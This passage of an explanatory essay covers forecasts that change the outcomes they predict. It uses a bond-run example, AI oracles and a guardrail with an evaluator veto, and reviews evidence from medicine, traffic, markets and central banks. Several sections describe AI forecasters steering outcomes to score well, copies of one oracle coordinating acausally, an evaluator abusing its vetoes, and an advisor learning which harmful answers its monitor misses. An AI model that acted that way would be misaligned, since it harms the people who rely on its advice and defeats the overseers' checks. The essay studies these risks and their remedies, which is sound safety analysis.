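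The panicking funds fear being the last to sell, so a warning that everyone will sell makes them sell too. The layers stay at 100, and the warning causes the failure it describes. Heitzig finds a similar variety in an example with three possible outcomes, where repeated forecasts can approach their limit steadily, zigzag across it or spiral toward it.

So adding layers doesn't steadily improve the forecast. Each layer correctly describes what publishing the previous layer would cause. For an advisor about to publish "95 if nobody sells", layer one is the relevant warning. With the cautious funds, publishing that warning would save the dealer.

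Repeated retraining can produce the same sequence without anyone planning it. Boeken and colleagues show that when builders retrain a forecaster on what happened after its last forecast, the new forecast matches the outcomes the old one produced, so each round adds a layer. They also show that the sequence stops after one round if the forecast states which plan people carry out and has no other effect on the outcome. The forecast is then correct for every plan that people adopted. For the bond, this would be a conditional forecast of the price for a given number of sellers.

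Layer one is already close to a conditional forecast, because it describes a world in which the funds act on the plan. The difference is that the text the funds react to is fixed before the advisor makes the forecast that the grader will score. If the builders publish the plan with the figure of 95, seal the layer-one forecast and wait, the advisor can't improve its score by changing what the funds read. But those rounds would ruin the dealer, as they would with the sealed forecast.

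If one system makes both forecasts and tries to maximize its total score, it could also distort the figure of 95 to make the funds' reaction easier to predict in layer one. Hudson and Treutlein raise a similar concern about letting an oracle influence the choice of its simpler replacement. Using a separate system for the first forecast would remove the opportunity to distort the figure in this way.

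### Several advisors that each leave themselves out

Suppose several advisors, instead of one, divide the 100 funds equally, and all of them recommend selling. In its no-adoption forecast, each advisor assumes that its own clients will hold but correctly predicts that the other advisors' clients will sell.

| Advisors | Sellers each forecast includes | Forecast price when selling ends | Forecast for the dealer |
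|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | survives |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | survives |
| 4 | 75 | 85 | survives |
| 5 | 80 | 84 | fails |
| 10 | 90 | 82 | fails |

In every case, all 100 funds sell and the dealer fails. With two to four advisors, each forecast includes some of the damage but does not predict the failure. With five or more, every advisor predicts the failure even though it leaves its own clients out of its forecast. Hudson and Treutlein explain that removing one oracle hardly changes a large group, so a forecast that leaves out one advisor's influence is almost the same as one that includes everyone's.

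But the recovered warning is misleading. Each of the ten advisors can truthfully tell its clients that the dealer will fail whether or not they sell. Each group may then conclude that its own sales do no harm, and the dealer fails because all ten groups reason this way and sell.

Using several advisors also removes the protection that withholding provides, as in the earlier example of two oracles that forecast chip prices. Suppose two advisors, A and B, forecast the bank run that had three self-consistent forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. Depositors read B's forecast when the draw withholds A's, and A's when it withholds B's, so both advisors can be right only if they settle on one of those three forecasts.

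The oracles' final forecasts can depend on their starting point. If A expects B to announce 50%, A calculates a 48% chance of a run. If B expects A to announce 48%, B calculates 45%. Repeating the calculation lowers both forecasts to 10%. If they had started from 70%, they would have risen to 90%, and the bank would probably have failed. Hudson and Treutlein argue that each additional oracle adds a step to this search, which ends when the oracles reach a self-consistent forecast or run out of computing power.

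Neither advisor gains by steering in this example, because the grader scores a forecast only if depositors haven't read it. But the incentive to steer can return if the advisors are copies of the same program. If A expects B to announce whatever A announces, A can treat B's public forecast as if A controlled it. A forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.090 for 10% or 90%, so both copies do best by predicting that a bank run is certain.

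Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle that reasons this way *acausal*, because A's choice is evidence about B's without causing it. They hope that training will produce oracles that consider only what their own answers cause, but acknowledge that the two kinds could behave identically on every training example and differ only later.

Advisors could avoid much of this by withholding their forecasts at the same time. If A and B each withhold 1% of their forecasts independently, depositors can still read B's forecast in 99% of the rounds where the grader scores A. If one random draw decides when both withhold, depositors read neither forecast in those rounds. But competing companies would have to agree on when to leave their customers without forecasts, and human forecasters would keep publishing.

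The same problem can arise with a single advisor if clients rephrase a question after the draw withholds the answer. If the draw withholds 1% of answers and clients always ask a second time, the share of rounds in which nobody reads an answer falls from 1% to 0.01%.

Answers to related questions can also reveal a withheld answer. A released forecast of the bond's price in April reveals much of a withheld forecast for March. Builders could withhold every answer about the bond for several months, but they would have to decide which questions are related, and clients would get no help in the meantime. An advisor that tries to maximize its future scores could also use its released answers to influence which questions people ask next, even if each sealed forecast cannot affect the world it describes.

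### A second system with a veto

The other approach keeps the no-adoption forecast and adds an evaluator, such as the second copy of the AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. When the safety rules are ambiguous, that copy considers several plausible readings and estimates the chance that the answer violates at least one of them. The system withholds the answer if that chance is too high. Fornasiere and colleagues also propose using another copy to filter out questions that would be harmful to answer.

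For a specified harm H and a proposed answer q, the guardrail designed by Bengio and colleagues calculates

logit P(H | do(release q)) − logit P(H | do(no answer)),

where logit is the log-odds. If the result reaches a limit, α, the system gives no answer. A negative result counts as zero, so the guardrail would release a warning that makes the specified harm less likely.

Suppose the dealer has a 1% chance of failing if the advisor is silent and a 90% chance if it tells every fund to sell. Releasing the advice multiplies the odds of failure by 891. If α corresponds to doubling the odds, the guardrail blocks the advice. The same limit would allow the chance of failure to rise from 1% to almost 2%, or from 50% to almost 67%. In percentage points, this limit is therefore much looser when the dealer is already in trouble.

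Small increases can add up, as in the earlier case of funds that consult the advisor one at a time. Ten answers that each nearly double the odds of failure could together raise its chance from 1% to about 91%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a total risk allowance and dividing it among a limited number of answers, or tracking how much risk the system has used, but they leave the details to future work. Builders would also have to show how the increases from separate answers combine.

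The guardrail also needs information about what other advisors are doing. Suppose two advisors each serve 50 funds, and each has its own guardrail. If each guardrail assumes that the other advisor will stay silent, it predicts a price of 90 and approves the advice to sell. All 100 funds then sell, and the dealer fails. If each assumes that the other advisor will release its advice, both guardrails block the advice, and nobody sells. Both outcomes are worse than letting 25 funds sell, which the guardrails can't arrange without coordinating.

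### Whether a veto restores the incentive to steer

To judge the danger of releasing advice, the evaluator has to forecast what people will do with it. That forecast is conditional on the advice being released, so a critic can argue that the design has only moved the incentive problem from the advisor to the evaluator.

The critic is right if the evaluator's score depends on what happens after its decisions. The evaluator then has the same incentives as an advisor graded only on the plans that clients adopt. If it can only lose points on released answers, it does best by exaggerating every risk until the system releases nothing. If each release also earns it a large enough bonus, it does best by understating risks.

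But making a conditional forecast doesn't by itself create an incentive to steer. Under consequence-invariant training, the evaluator gains nothing from either a release or a veto. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guardrail responds to consequences, since that is its purpose. It does so through a written rule that specifies the harm and the limit, and people can inspect both.

If training fails and the evaluator steers anyway, defenders can reply that its veto gives it far fewer options than an advisor has. An advisor that forecasts in whole percentages can choose any of 101 answers, and one that writes plans has far more options. The evaluator can only release or withhold the answer it is given. If the advisor gives a start-up a 10% chance of success, the evaluator can withhold that forecast but can't change it to 90%.

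This reply holds only if the system stops proposing forecasts after a veto. If it instead proposes the start-up's three self-consistent forecasts in turn until the evaluator approves one, the evaluator can choose 90% by blocking 10% and 80%. Vetoes on separate questions also give the evaluator more control. If 100 funds each ask whether to sell, the evaluator could ruin the dealer by approving 76 of the answers, or approve only 25 and decide which funds make a profit. Builders can reduce this power by having the system give a fixed fallback response after any veto and by limiting how many related answers one evaluator handles.

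An honest evaluator works best with an advisor that has no reason to deceive it. Suppose one answer in 100 is harmful by accident, and the evaluator misses one harmful answer in ten. If the two kinds of error are independent, one answer in 1,000 is harmful and gets through. But an advisor rewarded for the results of its advice might learn which harmful answers the evaluator misses, and the true rate would then be far higher. This risk is the best argument for keeping counterfactual training even when the warning comes from a conditional forecast.

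The errors may not be independent if both systems are copies of the same AI. Suppose both estimate that each sale lowers the bond's price by 0.05, when the true figure is 0.2. The advisor predicts that 100 sellers will get an average of 97.5, so it recommends selling. The evaluator predicts that the price will end at 95, well above the level at which the dealer fails, so it approves. A third copy with the same error would not help.

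### What a veto leaves unknown

A veto can prevent harm without anyone learning what the harm would have been. If the guardrail blocks the advice to sell, the funds hold their bonds and end up with 95 each. They don't learn that 25 of them could have sold safely for an average of 97.5. The system could publish the evaluator's reasons, but this would make a conditional forecast public, and the evaluator would then have to account for how people react to it.

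Heitzig suggests a guardrail that can release the answer, withhold it or defer. It would base its decision on the upper end of a range of probabilities for the harm. Suppose the limit is 10% and the evaluator's best estimate is 8%, with a range from 2% to 40%. The guardrail would not release the answer, because 40% is over the limit even though the best estimate is under it. It could refer the case to a person, who might approve the advice for a smaller group of funds.

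Vetoes also make the evaluator hard to test. The builders learn something about its forecast if it approves an answer and the dealer fails, but if it blocks the answer, nobody sells and they never observe what the advice would have done. The forecaster that Boeken and colleagues imagine escapes any penalty for its false traffic warning in the same way.

Suppose an evaluator blocks 20 answers out of 100, and one of the 80 released answers causes harm. The record would look the same whether the 20 blocked answers were all dangerous or all harmless. If the builders adjust the evaluator only when an approved answer causes harm, the evaluator will tend to become more cautious, because they never see what is lost when it blocks an answer unnecessarily.

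A lottery with reweighted scores could fill this gap, as it did for plans that clients reject, if the system sometimes released answers it would normally block. In the bond case, though, the system would then occasionally tell all 100 funds to sell when the evaluator predicts that this will ruin the dealer.

Builders can partly check the evaluator's estimates against the results of approved answers that are close to the limit. If the evaluator gives each of 1,000 released answers a 5% chance of causing minor harm, about 50 should cause it. A count far from 50 would show that the estimates are wrong. But a good result at 5% doesn't prove that the evaluator is right when it predicts a 90% chance of a dealer failing. Builders would have to judge that prediction using records of similar sales and what the evaluator has learned about how people respond to advice.

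## How large the harms of widely followed advice are in practice

We can't use the bond example to estimate how common or how large the harms of widely followed advice are, because it assumes both. Evidence from medicine, traffic, finance and central banking is more informative, though much of it comes from simulations.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The models were meant to predict who would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which produced rules that people could read, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

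Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, explain that hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than pneumonia patients as a whole. The forecast that these patients were at low risk was correct as long as hospitals kept doing this. But if doctors had admitted only the patients forecast to be at high risk, they would have sent the asthma patients home without the care that made them low-risk.

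Nobody acted on the forecast, so the harm this case is famous for didn't happen. The most accurate model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers rejected the network for a simpler model with an AUC of 0.77 because they feared that it had also learned the asthma pattern, along with others they couldn't see.

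A forecast of each patient's risk if sent home would have shown the danger if the model could have learned it. That would have been hard, because doctors had sent few asthma patients home and the records contained little evidence of what happens to them. Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting the outcome under each available treatment. They call these forecasts "counterfactual", but each is a conditional forecast of what would happen if the doctor adopted that treatment.

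### A model that looks better as patients do worse

If doctors had sent the asthma patients home, they would at least have noticed the mistake, because patients with a low forecast risk of death would have started dying. Following other models can cause harm that makes their forecasts look more accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients the model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who benefit most.

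For example, suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and that radiotherapy raises survival among those with fast-growing tumours from 30% to 50%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

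Ten more of every 100 patients die within six months. The AUC still rises because the model now better distinguishes patients who survive from those who die, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC would consider it a success.

A check of *calibration*, meaning whether the stated probabilities match what happens, would show that something had changed, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival and only 30% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that medical researchers check calibration much less often than ranking. A mismatch can also mean that patients are doing better than predicted, as when a model directs a good treatment to high-risk patients who would otherwise have gone without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions,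 because its use has changed nothing.

The total harm grows in proportion to the number of patients, but wider use also makes the error harder to find. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If the machines improved, nobody would learn that the excluded patients could now survive. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would leave the model with less data, but the data would reflect fewer of the model's own effects.

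The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are illustrations, so they show that such harm can go unnoticed but not how often it does. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Swiss unemployment offices. Using administrative data, Zezulka and Genin found in earlier work that the offices had been less likely to assign people at high risk of long-term unemployment to the most effective training programmes, although those people stood to gain the most. A model trained on these records would correctly predict poor results for high-risk people. If an office then reserved its best courses for people with better prospects, it would keep the prediction true.

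### Navigation apps in Rome and Milan

In traffic simulations, researchers can directly vary how many drivers follow a service's advice. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, requested routes across Florence, Milan and Rome in the morning rush hour from Google Maps and several competitors. They then simulated traffic with none, some or all of the drivers following one service, while the rest chose the fastest route with some random error. The services based their advice on typical traffic for that hour. This leaves out the extra cars that the advice itself sends down a road, though it isn't a pure no-adoption forecast, since typical traffic already includes people using apps.

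The researchers measured carbon dioxide emissions, which reflect congestion as well as distance. In heavy traffic in Rome, four services did more harm than good once enough drivers followed their advice.

| Service | Share of drivers at which emissions were lowest | Rise above the no-app level when too many followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
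| TomTom (fastest route) | 40% | 0.5% |

In Milan, by contrast, emissions in the same experiment fell by 19% to 22% when every driver followed Google Maps or TomTom. This was apparently because the apps moved cars onto main roads that had room for them, whereas Rome's main roads were already full. In light traffic, most services reduced emissions at any level of adoption. A forecast that left out adoption would therefore have missed a modest harm in Rome and a larger benefit in Milan.

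Cornacchia and colleagues found that navigation apps in Italy concentrated traffic on highways and major roads, rather than flooding quiet side streets as people often complain. These roads make up about 6% of the network, and their share of emissions in Florence rose from 18% to 36% as adoption went from zero to full. But the pattern depends on the city. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and found that apps move cars off it and onto the local arterial roads of Pasadena. Once about 17% of drivers use an app, travel times on the alternative routes become equal and switching routes no longer saves time.

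A conditional forecast reveals a harm only if someone asks about the people who suffer it. Even a perfect forecast of travel times that accounted for how many people follow the advice would leave out much of what people in such places object to. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, worn-out roads and danger outside schools, but gives no figures for them.

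Real routing apps can also make many drivers switch routes at the same time. According to *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020), the apps predict travel times from the current state of the network and show the predictions to everyone, so drivers may all leave a slow road for a fast one and jam it. Researchers have observed this "overreaction" in networks with routing apps. The same paper cites a study of cars fitted with GPS in which only about a third of drivers took the fastest available route, which suggests that many people don't follow the best advice.

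The Italian simulation is a set of conditional forecasts, one for each level of adoption, so this kind of forecast can show the harm. But Cornacchia and colleagues argue that an app company has no way to predict or enforce how many drivers will comply. Competition doesn't solve the problem either, since routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average and mixing the services gave similar results.

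### What investors have done with AI advice

Surveys of how many investors use AI can overstate its influence on the stock market. Business Today's *AI makes 64% of affluent Indians more willing to take investment risks* reports on a poll of 9,993 wealthy investors in ten markets, 89% of whom use AI. Only 12% named it as the strongest influence on their latest investment decision, compared with 37% who named a financial professional.

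Records of what people did support the same conclusion. Swedroe, in *AI Meets DIY*, summarises a 2026 study of an AI investment adviser by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman. The system recommended 4,535 portfolios over five months in 2024, and clients funded about one in ten. They tended to pick the riskier ones, so their investments were also less uniform than the advice.

Among people who do follow AI advice, the best measurement so far shows a benefit, with investors acting more alike and each becoming safer as a result. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, tracked the trades of US investors after their wealth-management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that investors gave up by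 holding too few different assets by 0.43 percentage points.

A natural experiment shows that AI affects trading in the market as a whole. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied eight ChatGPT outages during trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average, as Swedroe recounts in *The AI Trading Revolution*. According to the summary in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), trading volume dropped markedly, especially in companies with recent news, and AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. We can infer from the outages how much investors rely on ChatGPT, but not whether it tells them all to buy the same thing.

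The advice is fairly uniform. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from about 1,000 Americans, put them to GPT-5.2 and simulated a lifetime of following the answers. In the simulation, nearly everyone ended up owning shares, mostly through diversified funds. The model also used rules of thumb. IBTimes UK's *More Women Are Turning to AI for Financial Advice* reports that 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of ten, and over 98% of retirement withdrawals were 4% of assets or less.

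This simulation forecasts what happens if one household follows the advice, with investment returns that match US history. If tens of millions of households followed it, their buying would raise share prices, and later returns would be lower than the forecast. The error would probably be small if they moved their savings over decades, because other investors would have time to adjust. It would be much larger if they all received a message to sell on the same afternoon.

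### Simulated herds

Evidence of AI systems acting alike and causing damage comes only from simulated markets. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded sensibly to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was correlated across models, more strongly for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

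Correlation matters because independent errors cancel out in a crowd and shared errors don't. If each trader's leftover trades have variance σ² and any two traders have correlation ρ, the average across N traders has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. Ross and colleagues put the second term at about 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of nearly one half.

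They then let some of the models trade in a simulated market with an asset whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the models had accurate information, acting alike helped because they all bought after the jump, and the more of them there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. In another version, every model received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline. The comments also instructed the models to trade on the lower figure, so this version measures how well a planted falsehood spreads through identical models but doesn't estimate how often that happens.

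Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a simulated run on a mutual fund in which economists at the European Central Bank found less agreement among language models. Simple agents that learned by trial and error either all stayed or all withdrew, and leaned towards withdrawing even when the fund was sound. Language models reasoned about what the others would do, reached different conclusions and withdrew in unpredictable numbers. This fits the results of Ross and colleagues, because models can agree about what an asset is worth but disagree about who will panic. Disagreement doesn't guarantee safety, though. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading models in bank runs and similar situations, and found failures across the models unless enough agents committed early to staying.

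Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, come closest to a figure for real markets. They used 99.5 million holdings that US investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024, and concluded that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The range comes from the formula 1/(1 − r), where r combines the share of investors using AI, the similarity of their signals and the strength of the feedback from predictions to prices. Values of r from 0.15 to 0.35 give multipliers of 1.18 to 1.54. But Meng and Chen inferred the share of AI users, about 70%, from how similar the holdings had become, and they describe their estimate of the feedback as indirect. The 18% to 54% range comes from their model and has not been tested against an actual crash.

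The best real example of the mechanism predates AI advice. In August 2007, some funds that traded by similar mathematical rules sold, prices moved against the others, and they had to sell too. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) compares wealth-management apps whose clients all rely on the same AI to these funds. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed a simple version of the funds' strategy and found that it lost 6.85% in three days, even without borrowing, which multiplied the loss. It regained 5.92% on the fourth day, but funds that had already sold missed the recovery. A forecast for any one fund that assumed the others would keep their positions would have shown no problem.

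### What regulators have warned about

Official bodies have warned about herding for years without measuring it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in a 2024 report that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading more correlated and worsen market stress. It also said there was limited data on who uses AI, according to Investment Executive. Its follow-up report in October 2025 was largely about how authorities could collect such data, as summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

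The warnings grew stronger in 2026, but they cover many dangers besides herding. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the people the US Federal Reserve surveyed that autumn named AI as a notable risk. The worries it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings. Fed governor Michael Barr added herd-like trading, and AI agents that empty bank accounts faster than safeguards can respond. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) attributes that summer's warnings to high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), a speech to central bankers, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund was concerned mainly that fast automated trading could spread to markets that, unlike stock exchanges,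 have no mechanism for halting a panic.

None of this is evidence that AI advice has already caused a large herding loss, and the measured effects on investors are mostly small or beneficial. But that is weak reassurance about a rare event, because the strategies that lost money in August 2007 had also looked fine for years.

### The forecasts that central banks publish

Central banks have had to choose between no-adoption and conditional forecasts for decades. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate to control inflation, and it needs a forecast because the rate takes a year or two to have its full effect. To make that forecast, the bank must assume something about its own future decisions, and banks have tried three assumptions.

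The simplest assumption is that the bank's interest rate stays where it is. This is close to a no-adoption forecast, and it is useful because the bank needs to act if inflation would otherwise miss its target. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank both relied on this assumption in their early years of forecasting. Its weakness is that the exchange rates and bond yields used in the forecast already reflect the rate changes traders expect, so the forecast describes an economy in which people prepare for rate changes that never happen.

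In 2006 the European Central Bank switched to basing its forecasts on the interest rates that financial markets expect. This removes the contradiction but makes the reasoning circular, since traders are trying to guess what the bank will do. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford analysed the problem in 1997. If traders fully trusted the bank to keep inflation at 2%, they would always forecast 2%, and the bank could no longer use their forecasts to work out how to meet that target.

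New Zealand's central bank has published forecasts based on its own planned interest rate path since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. Each bank's forecasts are conditional on a plan that the bank itself carries out.

The Bank of England's forecasts of November 2022 show how much a forecast can depend on the assumed path of interest rates. The Bank had just raised its rate to 3%, and markets expected about 5.25% the following year. If rates followed that path, the Bank forecast a long recession, with inflation falling to zero within three years. If rates stayed at 3%, it forecast inflation a little above the 2% target after two years. The gap between the forecasts was a warning about the harm the expected rises would do, and the governor, Andrew Bailey, told the public that rates would probably have to rise by less than markets thought.

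Rates then rose to 5.25% anyway. The recession was short and shallow, and three years later inflation was above 3%. Energy prices and government support had changed in the meantime, so this wasn't a clean test of the forecast. Still, the conditional forecast included the plan's harm but greatly overestimated it. In a 2024 review of the Bank's methods, Bernanke recommended putting less emphasis on the market-based forecast and publishing more alternative scenarios.

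Sweden's experience is relevant to the worry that a forecaster will steer events to be proved right. In 2011 its central bank, the Riksbank, forecast that its own interest rate would be above 3% by 2014. It could have made the forecast come true by setting that rate. Instead it cut the rate to zero in October 2014 because inflation was too low. The Riksbank is responsible for controlling inflation, not for the accuracy of its rate forecasts, so it had little reason to protect its record. An AI advisor whose training rewarded accuracy would have more reason to do so.

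### Followers, similarity and speed

The size of an adoption harm depends on how many people follow the advice, how alike their actions are and how fast everyone else responds. The number of followers alone matters less than one might expect. If N clients are each equally likely to buy or sell about one unit, and the correlation between any two orders is ρ, the typical size of the net order is √(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

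| Clients | Unrelated orders (ρ = 0) | Slightly alike (ρ = 0.01) | Strongly alike (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 7,071 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,005 | 707,107 |

A correlation of 0.01 hardly matters with a hundred clients, but with a million it makes the net order a hundred times larger. A popular advisor could therefore move a market even if its clients differed in almost everything they did, as long as the advice pushed them slightly in the same direction. Ross and colleagues found a correlation of nearly one half between models facing the same scenario. Clients with different savings and questions would act less alike, but the table suggests they would have to differ a great deal before it was safe to ignore adoption.

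The faster people act on a forecast, the less time there is to correct it. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next morning. AI agents had no known part in that run, but it shows how short that time can be. Fast responses can also limit the damage. Other investors can buy when they notice that a price has fallen for no good reason, and drivers can take another road if they see a new jam in time.

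The harm is negligible when the advisor's followers are few compared with everyone else. In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that followers of an online portfolio built on ideas from Claude had invested $27 million. That is less than a millionth of the value of the US stock market, so for large companies' shares, a forecast that left out their trades would be almost exactly right. The same amount invested in one tiny company could change its share price substantially.

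## Experiments on whether trained forecasters steer outcomes

The main reason to distrust conditional forecasts is that an advisor can sometimes get a better score by steering outcomes. This matters only if training produces an advisor that steers. In experiments, some training methods have done so and others haven't, even with the same scoring rule.

### Why ordinary training can miss the incentive

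Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. After each example, the training program adjusts the network's settings in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that example. Suppose a network announces probability p, and the true chance of the event is then q, which rises at rate s as p rises. The slope of the expected Brier loss is

2(p − q) + s(1 − 2p).

The first term comes from the forecast's error and the second from its influence on the outcome. Ordinary gradient descent treats each recorded outcome as fixed, so it uses only the first term. If it converges, it converges to a self-consistent forecast, where p = q. For the company whose chance of failing was 52.5% plus a quarter of the announced chance, that forecast is 70%. A method that used both terms would reach 80%.

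Ordinary training can still do damage. In the bank run example, a network that starts just above 60% drifts up to 90%, and the bank probably fails, although nothing rewarded the network for steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a case where training never settles. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% with normal care and 20% with extra care. Low forecasts lead to many deaths, which push later forecasts up until the patients get extra care. Fewer then die, which pushes the forecasts back down. A forecaster that minimized its full expected loss, including the effect of its forecast on care, would instead announce exactly 70%. These patients would then miss the extra care, and 90% would die. The forecaster's expected loss would be 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast high enough to get them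 the care.

Some researchers include the second term on purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes its field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) found that such training can produce more biased forecasts and push average outcomes to extremes, because it trades more error for less uncertainty.

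### Learners that changed their own future data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed with very simple tests that a model can also learn to respond to the incentive during training when nobody includes it on purpose.

In one test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess within any single round is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected loss by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to guess above 0.5.

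The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. In large populations, learners often came to guess above 0.5. Their gradients still did not account for the next round, but learners that happened to guess high got easier numbers later, so they scored well and were copied.

In another test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the learner only on its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Ordinary learners passed this test too, but those trained with population-based training again often failed it.

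Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each move, failed even without selection between learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeats its last move, so cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −0.5. The learner therefore credits cooperation with points that came from the previous move. This is the same error as mistaking P(Y | adoption) for P(Y | do(adoption)).

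Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round, so that another learner benefits from its influence. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one set-up with ten learners.

It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones and could attract or drive away readers. Population-based training made the site's predictions of clicks more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. At the same accuracy, learners from population-based training changed their readers more than ordinary learners did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was lower.

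These models were tiny, and their environments were built to contain an easy opportunity for influence, so the failure rates are weak evidence about real advisors. But the way population-based training failed supports Bengio and colleagues' ban on choosing between versions of an advisor by their results with clients, because that is the same kind of selection done by hand.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

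Hudson's remedy in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to have at least two forecasters answer the same question and to score each on how much better it does than the others. With two forecasters and the Brier loss, the first one's expected score is

[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which made predictable outcomes attractive, cancels. Making the world easier to predict helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains an advantage.

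The method also works when a client chooses among several plans. Both forecasters report on every plan, and the client scores them only on the plan it adopts. For each plan, the client uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose again that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has 10%, and that both forecasters are honest about B.

| Forecaster 1 on plan A | Forecaster 2 on plan A | Client adopts | Score of forecaster 1 | Score of forecaster 2 |
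|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | A | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 5% | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one forecaster lies about A, it loses 0.30 points and the client's choice doesn't change. If both lie, the client adopts B, but either forecaster could gain 0.30 points by switching to the truth.

Having the client act on the more favourable forecast also discourages exaggeration. Suppose B's true chance is 10% but both forecasters report 90%, so the client adopts B. Either forecaster can then gain 0.64 by reporting 10% instead, because the client will still adopt B based on the other's 90%.

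Hudson proved that whenever no forecaster in a zero-sum competition can gain by changing only its own report, the client adopts the best plan and gets an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this, so builders are unlikely to choose one by accident.

Forecasts for rejected plans are less reliable, but they can't be too far off. Suppose A is at 60%, B's chance of success is 50% instead of 10%, and one forecaster reports 30% for B. The other can report 61% to get B adopted, and gains because 61% is closer to the truth than 30%. The same strategy works against any report for B below about 40%.

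The client can get honest forecasts for more plans if it chooses between them by lottery. The earlier remedy for decision markets required giving every plan some chance of being adopted, however harmful it was. With joint scoring, the client can exclude any plan it finds unacceptable, so the 100 funds would never have to carry out a sale that they expected to ruin the dealer. They would learn that the plan was bad enough to exclude, but might not get an honest estimate of how bad it was.

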